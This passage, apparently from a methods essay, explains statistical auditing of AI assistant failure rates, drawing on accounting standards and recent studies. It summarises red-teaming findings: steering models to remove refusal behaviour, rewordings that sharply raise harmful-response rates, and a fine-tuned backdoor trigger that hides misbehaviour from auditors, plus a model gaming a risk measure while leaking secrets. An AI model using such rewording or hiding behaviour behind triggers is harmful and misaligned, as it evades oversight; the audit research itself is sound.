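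Auditors who recognise that a larger sample won't work must also choose a test that will. Participants had to choose between checking the estimates against documents from suppliers and subcontractors, and asking customers how far each contract had progressed. When the missing costs appeared in subcontractors' documents, both methods would work and checking documents was cheaper. When the engineer had instead failed to consult the company's own project supervisors, no outside document contained the missing information, but 24 of 38 auditors still chose the documents. Mauldin and Wolfe attribute this to habit: auditors check documents more often than they do anything else, so that method comes to mind first.

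Real auditors can consult colleagues and have much more material to work with, so the 33% is not an estimate of how often audits go wrong in this way. But the participants had been told about the bias and its direction, an advantage real auditors often lack.

For an AI auditor, the equivalent of the engineer's report is often an automatic grader. The coffee brand's automatic check had missed every defect in 100 conversations. Running it on 10,000 conversations would probably have found no defects again and produced a much lower upper bound on the defect rate. To find the defects, the auditor would have to use different evidence, such as a sample that people read or a list of orders that customers complained about.

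### From accountants to AI auditors

The accountants in these studies worked under written rules that required projection, and many had training and supervisors, but some still left errors out of their projections. AI auditors without such rules are freer to do the same, and one failed conversation in 400 probably looks even less material than a €100 mistake in an invoice. Developers can also usually offer containment information, because they know the system better than the auditor and can nearly always name something specific about a failure.

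However, an AI auditor can often enlarge a sample easily. A financial auditor may have to wait weeks for customers to confirm what they owe, while an AI auditor can draw another 600 conversations from the logs in seconds, although someone still has to read them. The AI auditor therefore has much less practical excuse for arguing about a single failure instead of checking more conversations.

The research on accountants offers some support, mostly indirect, for strict rules. Auditors at more structured firms projected more errors, and at least one large firm decided the simplest policy was to prohibit auditors from setting any error aside as an anomaly. An organisation that commissions AI audits could do the same, or require someone outside the audit team to approve every exception.

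A simple experiment could test whether AI auditors respond to explanations as accountants do. Researchers could show evaluators the assistant's 4 failures, tell a random half of the evaluators that one failure came from a leftover test record, and ask everyone to estimate the monthly failure rate. If 30% of evaluators left that failure out without the explanation and 60% did with it, an experiment with about 84 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The studies of state auditors and of biased estimates had roughly that many participants.

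## Experiments that estimate how often language models fail

An AI auditor can enlarge a sample by testing more prompts or by collecting more responses to the same prompts. Repeating a prompt requires no new material and provides some information, because a model's answers vary between attempts. But 400 responses to a few prompts usually provide much less information about the failure rate than one response to each of 400 prompts.

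### Prompts and responses

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of chance in a test result:

total variance = variance between prompts + variance between responses to the same prompt

Collecting more responses to each prompt reduces only the error caused by variation between responses to the same prompt. An auditor with a million responses to each of 40 prompts would know almost exactly how the assistant behaves on those prompts, but not how typical the prompts are.

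The 400 conversations from the logs don't have this problem, because the auditor drew each one separately and each contains the response the customer actually received. But suppose the auditor wants to test a new version before release, and so draws 40 customer messages at random from the logs and collects 10 responses to each, for a total of 400. If one message in 40 makes the new version fail 40% of the time and the others never make it fail, the overall failure rate is 1%.

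If the auditor had used 400 different messages, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 2%. With 40 messages it is 37%, because the sample often contains none of the messages that trigger failures. An auditor who treated the 400 clean responses as independent would report an upper bound of 0.75%, which is below the true rate. The auditor knows only that none of 40 messages caused a failure in ten tries, so the upper bound on the share of messages that would cause a failure in ten tries is 7.2%.

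Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of responses / design effect

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between groups, in this case prompts. In the example, the variance between messages is 0.0039 and the total variance is 0.0099, so ρ is 0.39.

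| Intraclass correlation | Design effect with 10 responses per prompt | What 400 responses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 |
| 0.26 | 3.3 | 120 |
| 0.39 | 4.5 | 88 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.26 between responses to the same prompt is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses per prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258. At that correlation, its 2,400 responses estimate a rate about as precisely as 407 independent responses would.

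The simplest remedy is to calculate a failure rate for each prompt and then a standard error from the 40 rates. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites Miller's guidance to do this. If 4 of 400 responses are failures, the estimated rate is 1%, but the standard error is 1 percentage point if all 4 come from one prompt and about half that if they come from four prompts. *GYROval* also cites a rule of thumb that such methods need about 50 groups, because with fewer they tend to understate the uncertainty, so 40 prompts are slightly too few. For rare failures, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure probability vary from prompt to prompt, and advises against putting the effective sample size into the formula for an exact interval.

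Repeating prompts is more useful for other questions. An auditor has to repeat a particular prompt to find out whether it is risky. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts. Repetition also helps when comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that pairing the results and averaging repeated answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. To estimate a failure rate, however, an auditor who can grade only 400 responses should use 400 prompts once each.

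### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

A model can fail so rarely on a given prompt that a few responses almost never include a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models. The requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used no jailbreaks. The researchers first collected one response to each request with randomness turned off, then 10,000 to each with it turned on.

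| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Each further attempt raises the chance of at least one harmful response, so the figures in the last column are not failure rates. They are also reliable only if the grader is very accurate. If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests.

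To estimate the probability of a harmful response to each request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, the method of inverse-probability weighting applied to the model's own outputs. They made an unsafe copy of each model, collected responses from the copy, and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original was to produce it:

estimated probability = average of (p / q) × h

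For each response, p is its probability under the original model, q is its probability under the unsafe copy, and h is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. Both models assign a probability to every word they could produce, so anyone with access to them can calculate p and q exactly. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 responses from the copy are harmful, and each harmful response is 5,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original. Each harmful response then counts as p/q, or 1/5,000, and the estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,000 responses from the original would have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

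They made the unsafe copies by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and used the difference to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less often. If they removed too much, the copy became so unlike the original that a few responses with large weights dominated the estimate. They therefore mixed the copy's word probabilities with the original's, and let the original take over after the first part of a response. They chose the strength of each adjustment through a search using 10% of the requests.

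With 1,000 responses per request, importance sampling gave estimates that were mostly close to those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also tested how often two of the models invented facts or flattered the user when asked harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of a fictional tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

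The benchmark of 10,000 responses is imprecise when harmful responses are rare. If 10 of them are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 5 to 18 per 10,000. The accuracy comparison also leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful responses. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

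The estimate can also be badly wrong if the unsafe copy fails in different ways from the original. If half of the original's failures are of a kind the copy almost never produces, the estimate will usually be about half the true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the rates of rare failures using pairs of models from before and after safety training. The method reverses the training's effect on word probabilities, then exaggerates the reversal to make failures common enough to count. It then fits a line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extrapolates back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 graded responses, the method worked for rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Reweighting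 was more accurate on short pieces of code, where failures took only one form. On longer programs, where failures took several forms, reweighting sometimes produced large errors that extrapolation avoided.

Both methods require access to the models' word probabilities, and steering also requires access to their internals. A developer can use these methods, but an outside auditor who can only send prompts and read replies cannot.

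### One request in 25 wordings

An accurate estimate of the probability that one prompt gets a harmful response is of little use for predicting the probability for a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and then estimated the probability of a harmful response to every version.

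The probabilities often differed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million for a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and 19% for a rewrite that asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". The most harmful rewrite raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

These are extreme cases, because the researchers compared the original with the worst of 25 rewrites. The highest of many estimates also tends to be too high by chance, so they checked 100 requests by ordinary sampling, with 100 responses to each version.

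| Model | Requests with a harmful response, original wording | With the most harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The differences are therefore real, although they don't show the effect of a typical rewording. If one wording out of 25 fails 19% of the time and the others almost never do, the average failure rate is about 0.8%. An auditor who tested any one of the other 24 wordings 1,000 times would probably conclude that the request was safe. In the assistant's audit, the auditor should therefore sample refund questions as customers wrote them instead of writing one representative question. Rewording also matters for any claim that a failure is confined to one prompt.

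### From a small test to a large deployment

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If F is the share of tested requests whose probability of a harmful response is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of the tested requests have more than a 10% probability of harm, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 new requests does too.

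The researchers divided their 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30% for the test and treating the rest as a deployment. Their predictions were close to the results in the deployment set. But because they divided the rewrites rather than the original requests, the test included on average 7 or 8 versions of each request, and almost every request in the deployment set was a rewording of one they had already tested. The result supports predictions for new wordings of known requests, but is weak evidence about requests on other subjects. All of the requests were also harmful by design, so the study does not estimate a failure rate in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, an auditor would have to draw prompts from real traffic and could then apply importance sampling to each.

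The formula also cannot describe prompts that are more likely to cause a failure than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict those by extrapolation. They measured each test prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This distinguishes between prompts even if no failure occurs, since one may have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 100 million.

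The method assumes that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved as the number of prompts grew tenfold. If that pattern continues, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 will have a probability of 10%. A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts could then predict the highest failure probability in a deployment a hundred times larger.

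More exactly, the researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions, though not for all. The forecast also assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

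Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is a proxy for harmful help in general.

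The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of 10 must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities and would make no practical difference.

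The forecasts were better for some other quantities. For the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeded a given threshold, they were typically off by a factor of about 6. When the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word, the forecast of the worst prompt was typically off by a factor of only 1.5, though these forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts.

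#### A later test on real users' prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the same forecast to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others (1.8 orders of magnitude).

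Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail. The highest scores may not continue in a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that the deployment contains. Drawing the test at random from real traffic does not prevent the second problem. Suppose one customer message in 5,000, or about 200 a month, contains a trick that reliably breaks the assistant. A random sample of 400 messages has a 92% chance of containing none of these, and a line fitted to such a sample would describe only the other messages.

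This may explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. Their prompts for each substance came from one model following one instruction, and were probably more alike than real users' prompts. Their forecasts also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they did not examine what happens when users change their behaviour after release.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that its worst cases fall on the line used for the forecast. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the squared forecast error to about a third. But a model can learn to score well on a measure of risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking a secret later in its reply, so they recommend checking the model with measures that weren't used in training.

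### Chosen tasks and random tasks

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) allows a direct comparison between results on legal tasks that researchers picked and results on legal tasks drawn at random. The study compared language models that answered legal questions alone with a tool from the researchers' company, Aethis, in which a language model extracts the facts of a case and a conventional program applies the legal rule. It used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of 162.

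The researchers picked three of the tasks because they involved rules with several conditions, which the tool was designed for. They then drew six more at random from the 153 LegalBench tasks they had not yet used, and committed to the selection before reading the task descriptions. Adding up their published results gives these accuracies:

| Tasks | Cases | Aethis tool | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
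|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen | 99 | 97.0% | 75.8% | 88.9% |
| Six random | 850 | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% |

On the chosen tasks, the tool's advantage was 21 percentage points over Sonnet and 8 over Opus. On the random tasks, it was 0.9 points over Sonnet and 1.5 over Opus. The largest advantage the researchers report over either model, 41 points, comes from one chosen task with 27 cases. The tool got all 27 right, and Sonnet got 16. The researchers describe the advantage on random tasks as 1 to 3 points, but it ranged from −1.8 to +7.1 on individual random tasks.

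The 850 random cases are also less informative than they appear, because they come from only six tasks, one of which supplied 347 cases. Projecting the result to all 153 tasks requires treating each task as the sampling unit. The average difference across the six tasks is 0.7 points against Sonnet (95% confidence interval about −1.3 to 2.6) and 1.8 points against Opus (about −1.4 to 5.0). Both intervals include zero, so the tool may have no advantage on randomly drawn tasks.

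Selection probably explains only part of the difference. While developing the tool, the researchers used all the test data for the three chosen tasks, including cases they later counted in the results. For the random tasks, they kept the final cases separate. The results on the chosen tasks may still be a fair guide for a customer whose rules have many conditions, but they are a poor guide to legal questions in general, just as a red team's success rate is a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary conversations.

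The study also tested a third model, GPT-5.4, whose results depended heavily on the form of the prompt. On one random task it answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases. When the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt, its accuracy on held-out cases rose from 54% to 93%. Including its results in the comparison would have made the tool's advantage on the random tasks look much larger for a reason unrelated to the tool.

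### Correcting for an unreliable grader

LegalBench has an answer key, but most chatbot tests don't. Angell and colleagues had more than 3 million ordinary responses from each model to grade, too many for people, so they had to use another model as the grader. A model grader biases the projected failure rate unless the number of responses it wrongly flags happens to equal the number of failures it misses.

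*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports error rates from a real test, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It labelled as similar 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones (3.2%). If a grader with these error rates read the assistant's 400 conversations, it would catch 3 or 4 of the 4 failures and wrongly flag about 13 of the 396 acceptable conversations. Projecting from 16 flags without correction would give 40,000 failures a month instead of 10,000.

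The Rogan–Gladen correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI graders, removes this bias:

true rate = (4% − 3.2%) / (87.1% − 3.2%) ≈ 1%

This seemingly reassuring result is uncertain because the false-positive rate comes from only 94 pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 9%. At 0.7%, the corrected failure rate would be nearly 4%, and at 9% it would be negative. When the true failure rate is 1%, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the result 99 times as much as an equal error in the share of failures caught.

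People would have to grade about 6,700 acceptable conversations to reduce the uncertainty due to the false-positive rate to ±0.5 percentage points. They could estimate the failure rate just as precisely by reading about 1,500 random conversations, without using the grader.

An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human grades and uses the AI grader only to adjust them:

estimate = human failure rate + λ × (grader's rate in the large set − grader's rate in the human-graded set)

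The auditor chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people read the 400 conversations and find 4 failures, while the grader flags 4.0% of those conversations and 4.4% of the whole month. The sample apparently contained slightly fewer suspicious conversations than the month as a whole, so with the best λ, about 0.21, the estimate rises from 1% to 1.09%. This method is safer, but with this grader, automatically grading all 1,000,000 conversations would improve precision only about as much as having people read 90 more.

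Running the same grader repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from various models. On one benchmark, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By the design-effect formula, even an unlimited number of ratings with a correlation of 0.5 is worth only two independent ones.

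False alarms can distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. An ordinary refusal is more likely to come from the original model than from the unsafe copy, so its weight is above 1. If the grader labels one such refusal harmful in a sample of 1,000 responses, the estimate rises by more than 1 in 1,000. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the estimate is then more than ten times too high.

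A grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so rates measured on one version of an assistant may not hold for the next (Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*). Youden's J, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A developer who corrects the failure rates of two versions of an assistant therefore needs human grades for both.

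## Tests of whether an AI failure is confined to one cause or one kind of input

The developer and the auditor may agree that 4 of the 400 sampled conversations are failures but disagree about how widely one of those failures occurs. The developer might blame a wrongly promised refund on an outdated document, or say that the assistant makes this mistake only in Portuguese. ISA 530 lets the auditor leave a failure out of the projection only with a high degree of certainty that the rest of the population is unaffected. Reaching that certainty depends largely on whether the cause is in the software around the model or in the model itself.

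A rough calculation shows how much evidence this takes. If the failure was the only one of its kind in the month, a random sample of 400 had a 1 in 2,500 chance of including it. If there were 2,500 such failures, the sample had a 37% chance of including exactly one. An auditor who thought the two cases equally likely before sampling should now favour the second by about 900 to 1.

The developer could reply that the sample was likely to include a one-off failure because a month contains many of them, but then the other failures count as well.

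A plausible story can't overcome odds of 900 to 1. A complete list of the affected conversations could.

### Causes that leave a list

The assistant consists of a language model and ordinary software that selects the model version for each conversation, fetches the company's documents and adds instructions. This software can send Portuguese customers to an obsolete model, fetch a corrupted refund policy or apply a configuration that someone changed by mistake. If the logs record the model version, documents and configuration for each conversation, the auditor can list every conversation that the fault affected.

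A fault outside the model can still cause many failures. COSO, an American body whose framework many companies use for their internal controls, published guidance on AI in 2026. According to Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*, small errors in mapping data from one system to another can silently corrupt large datasets. A company that traces one failure to such an error may therefore have thousands more with the same cause.

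The developer also has to show that the fault caused the failure. The auditor can replay the conversation 20 times with the outdated refund policy and 20 times with the current one. If the assistant fails 15 times with the old policy and never with the current one, the old policy clearly contributes to the failure. But 20 replays without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% under the current policy. It takes about 300 such replays to lower that upper bound to 1%.

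Causes can also combine. Perhaps the assistant promises refunds whenever a document is ambiguous, and the outdated policy was ambiguous. A list of conversations that used this policy would then miss failures involving other ambiguous documents. The auditor can test for this by replaying conversations with other documents that are ambiguous in the same way.

If a failure's cause lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and the model uses to calculate every reply, no log entry marks the conversations that cause affected. The auditor could grade all 1,000,000 of the month's conversations and list the failures, subject to any grading mistakes, but the list wouldn't identify the inputs that will cause the same failure next month.

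An automated search of the logs may find more possible failures than the auditor hoped. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) describes a dispute about this in financial auditing. Some regulators thought the board's earlier guidance would let auditors ignore a large number of exceptions that a software tool had flagged and go back to ordinary sampling. The regulators objected that auditors cannot "unsee" what they have seen. Likewise, an auditor who searches the assistant's logs to confirm that a fault was isolated, and finds 3,000 other suspicious conversations, has to deal with them.

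### Why one software error usually means many

Financial auditors have long assumed that software repeats its mistakes. AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2020) lists the ability to "consistently apply predefined business rules" as one of the benefits of information technology for companies. If a billing program adds 2% tax to a type of product instead of 20%, one wrong invoice implies that every invoice for that type of product has been wrong since someone last changed the rule. The auditor can find them all with a database query.

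This assumption is harsher than projection, because it treats a single error as affecting every like case. It also makes correct results more informative. If the program calculates one invoice correctly, and the auditor has evidence that nobody changed the program during the year, the auditor has good reason to expect it to calculate similar invoices correctly. The auditor has to test more of a clerk's work, because a clerk who gets one invoice right may get the next one wrong.

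The assumption still needs support, because paragraph 10 of *ISA 330* requires auditors who test a control to obtain evidence about how the company applied it at relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or by what means. For conventional software, much of that evidence concerns whether anyone changed the program.

A language model whose outputs are partly random can give different answers to the same question even when the program hasn't changed. Suppose a company uses one to check payments, and it wrongly approves 5% of those it should stop. A test with one improper payment would have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. The auditor would need 59 such tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the same number as for a control that a person carries out.

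Turning off a language model's randomness may make it give the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same input, but auditors need consistency across similar cases. A billing program's rule defines which cases are alike, whereas two requests to a language model that look alike to a person can have very different chances of failure, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded harmful requests.

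A weaker version of the assumption still seems reasonable. As long as the model, its instructions and its tools stay the same, the *probability* of failure on a given input should too. One failure implies some chance of failure whenever that input recurs, and probably on some similar inputs, but the auditor has to sample to estimate the failure rate.

The 2026 draft of ISA 330 addresses the problem in three explanatory paragraphs, A59, A62 and A63. The AUASB's consultation paper says they cover the possible impact of emerging technologies on auditors' considerations about whether automated controls operate consistently, and asks readers whether they support the new material. Because the paragraphs are explanatory, they would not add a separate requirement for AI. The same draft would let auditors rely on tests of controls alone for some risks, which makes wrongly assuming that a control operates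 consistently more serious.

The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board prefers principles to rules about particular technologies because technology changes quickly. This is sensible, but it leaves the auditor to decide how many times to test a control that contains a language model. The question is already a practical one, as one in three audit partners in a survey the IAASB cites reported that companies in their main industry were using AI in financial reporting or planning to.

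The board has been considering whether auditors must always understand how their own AI tools reach their outputs, or whether they can sometimes evaluate the outputs instead. The auditor of the assistant may likewise have to rely on a sample of outputs, because nobody can trace a reply through the weights in enough detail. A sample can support a failure rate, but it cannot provide the list of affected cases that isolation requires.

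### Testing a pattern before believing it

A developer who can't list the affected inputs may still be able to describe them. Perhaps the failures occur in long conversations, or when a customer mentions two orders. An auditor who looks through enough features will find one that the failures share by chance, so the pattern needs a test.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure for this called JANUS. Before looking at the errors in the test data, the auditor must settle on a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. JANUS then divides the test questions into two sets, one for finding patterns and one for checking them.

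In the first set, JANUS calculates the error rate among questions with each property and among those without it. The difference between the two rates is the size of the pattern. To learn how large a difference chance can produce, JANUS shuffles a property's yes and no labels among the questions, keeping the number of each the same. The shuffled property, called a decoy, has no connection to the errors, so any difference it shows is a coincidence.

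JANUS uses the decoys to choose a threshold. If L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of real properties and decoys whose differences reach a proposed threshold, it calculates

estimated share of false patterns = (L/K) × D / R

The procedure picks the lowest threshold at which chance would produce at most 10% of the differences observed among the real properties. For example, suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 12 of 200 decoys show a difference of at least 25 percentage points. Since 6% of the decoys reach that threshold, chance would produce about 0.6 such differences among the 10 real properties. That is 10% of the 6 observed, so a threshold of 25 points is just acceptable.

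Patterns that pass go on to the second set of questions. JANUS confirms a pattern only if the same group again has the higher error rate, the difference is at least 10 points, and both groups contain enough questions.

Repantis and colleagues tested the procedure on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. They designed one set of questions, in which the model had to follow a trail through several tables to find a code. The other two sets came from the public benchmarks MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which uses long documents. They also ran SliceLine, an existing program that searches for groups of examples with high error rates.

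| | Table lookups | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Overall error rate | 36% | 44% | 51% |
| Properties JANUS tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Patterns JANUS confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Error rates in groups SliceLine found | 88–95% | 55–57% | 85–93% |

For the table lookups, five of the six confirmed patterns involved questions that required a longer trail, which was the difficulty the researchers had built in. The sixth was a lower error rate when the rows needed were near the ends of the tables.

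On the public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed nothing, although SliceLine found groups that look like obvious places to investigate. One LongBench group with a 93% error rate combined a shorter document, a question that shared many words with the document, and a low density of names and similar phrases. A developer could easily write a convincing explanation for that group.

However, JANUS did not show that SliceLine's groups were false. SliceLine searched combinations of properties, and the researchers did not test the same set of candidates with JANUS. They did follow up one apparent LongBench pattern in a separate analysis. Questions with a high density of names had an error rate 36 points lower than the others in the first set, but only 5 points lower in the second. The gap would be expected to shrink if the researchers had noticed the pattern partly because chance exaggerated it.

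Failure to confirm a pattern is also weak evidence that none exists. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Its confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 or 37 points for the table-lookup and MuSiQue samples, and 46 or 47 points for the LongBench sample.

The decoys have no clear advantage over older methods either. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once, selected the same six patterns in the table lookups and none in the benchmarks. In simulations of LongBench without any real patterns, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same second check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the JANUS figure to 3.7% in a similar simulation. The list fixed in advance and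 the separate data for checking are probably the most useful parts for an auditor.

#### A real pattern is not containment

A failure can follow a strong, confirmed pattern without being confined to it. In the table lookups, where the strongest pattern was trail length, the model got 65% of the questions with a long trail wrong and 7.5% of the others. Those other questions accounted for 6 of the 58 errors, so a developer who said that the model fails only on long trails would be wrong about those 6.

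To claim that failures are confined to a group, the developer needs evidence that they are rare or impossible outside it. JANUS only tests whether failures are less common outside the group than inside it.

The 10-point minimum is also hard to meet for the assistant, because only 1% of its conversations are failures. If half of all conversations share a property, the failure rates with and without it can differ by at most 2 points, even if every failure has the property. A 10-point difference is possible only if the property applies to about 10% of conversations or fewer. An auditor who wants to test patterns in rare failures would have to choose a different minimum or collect more failures first.

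A narrow property can provide much stronger evidence. If the auditor had named Portuguese in advance, the probability that all 4 failures would fall by chance among the sample's 20 Portuguese conversations would be about 1 in 200,000. Even if the auditor had considered 1,000 equally narrow groups, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Portuguese conversations almost certainly fail more often. But the 380 clean conversations in other languages are still consistent with up to about 7,500 failures a month in those languages, however strong the pattern in Portuguese is.

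### A narrow cause with broad effects

The developer may have another reason to believe the failure is contained if it knows what went wrong in training. For example, if it recently trained the assistant on badly written replies about deliveries, it might argue that only conversations about deliveries are at risk.

A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment*, makes this argument much less convincing. They fine-tuned safety-trained language models on examples in which an assistant answers with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the resulting models wrote insecure code, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

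Betley and colleagues reported that the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected. On 48 other questions, which they had preregistered before testing, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions.

The gap between 20% and 6% is a good reason to prefer the preregistered 6%, just as the legal tasks that Simpson and colleagues drew at random were preferable to the ones they chose. But the researchers also wrote the preregistered questions, so 6% is not the rate at which the model would misbehave with ordinary users. The important finding for an auditor is that the rate was well above zero on subjects unrelated to code.

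An auditor also can't tell from the subject of the training data how far the damage will spread. When the researchers trained models on insecure code, the effects were broad in one context but did not appear when the code was presented as educational. They did not appear with secure code either. A developer who knows only that the bad examples concerned deliveries can't infer that the failures will too.

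*Emergent Misalignment* also describes a failure confined to one kind of input. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, and the model's broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger. A fault in the weights can therefore, in principle, be limited to a clearly defined set of inputs. But the researchers knew the trigger because they had chosen it, and an auditor who did not know it could test the model at length without finding the misbehaviour.

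These experiments show that a narrow fault in training can have broad effects, but not how often it does. The researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples, and most failures of a customer-service assistant probably have less dramatic causes. But because a narrow cause in training is not evidence of narrow effects, the developer has to test other subjects directly.

That test can need fairly few conversations if the failures have spread widely. If the assistant now failed in 6% of conversations on other subjects, a random sample of 49 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations.

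### What a successful repair proves

Developers often respond to a failed test by repairing the system and running the failed prompts again. Even if all the prompts then pass, the problem may not have been confined to what they repaired.

If failures are random, rerunning the failed conversations can suggest an improvement even when the developer has changed nothing. If each conversation has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 96% chance that all 4 failed conversations will pass when rerun. The results seem to improve because the rerun includes only conversations that had just failed, some or all of them by chance.

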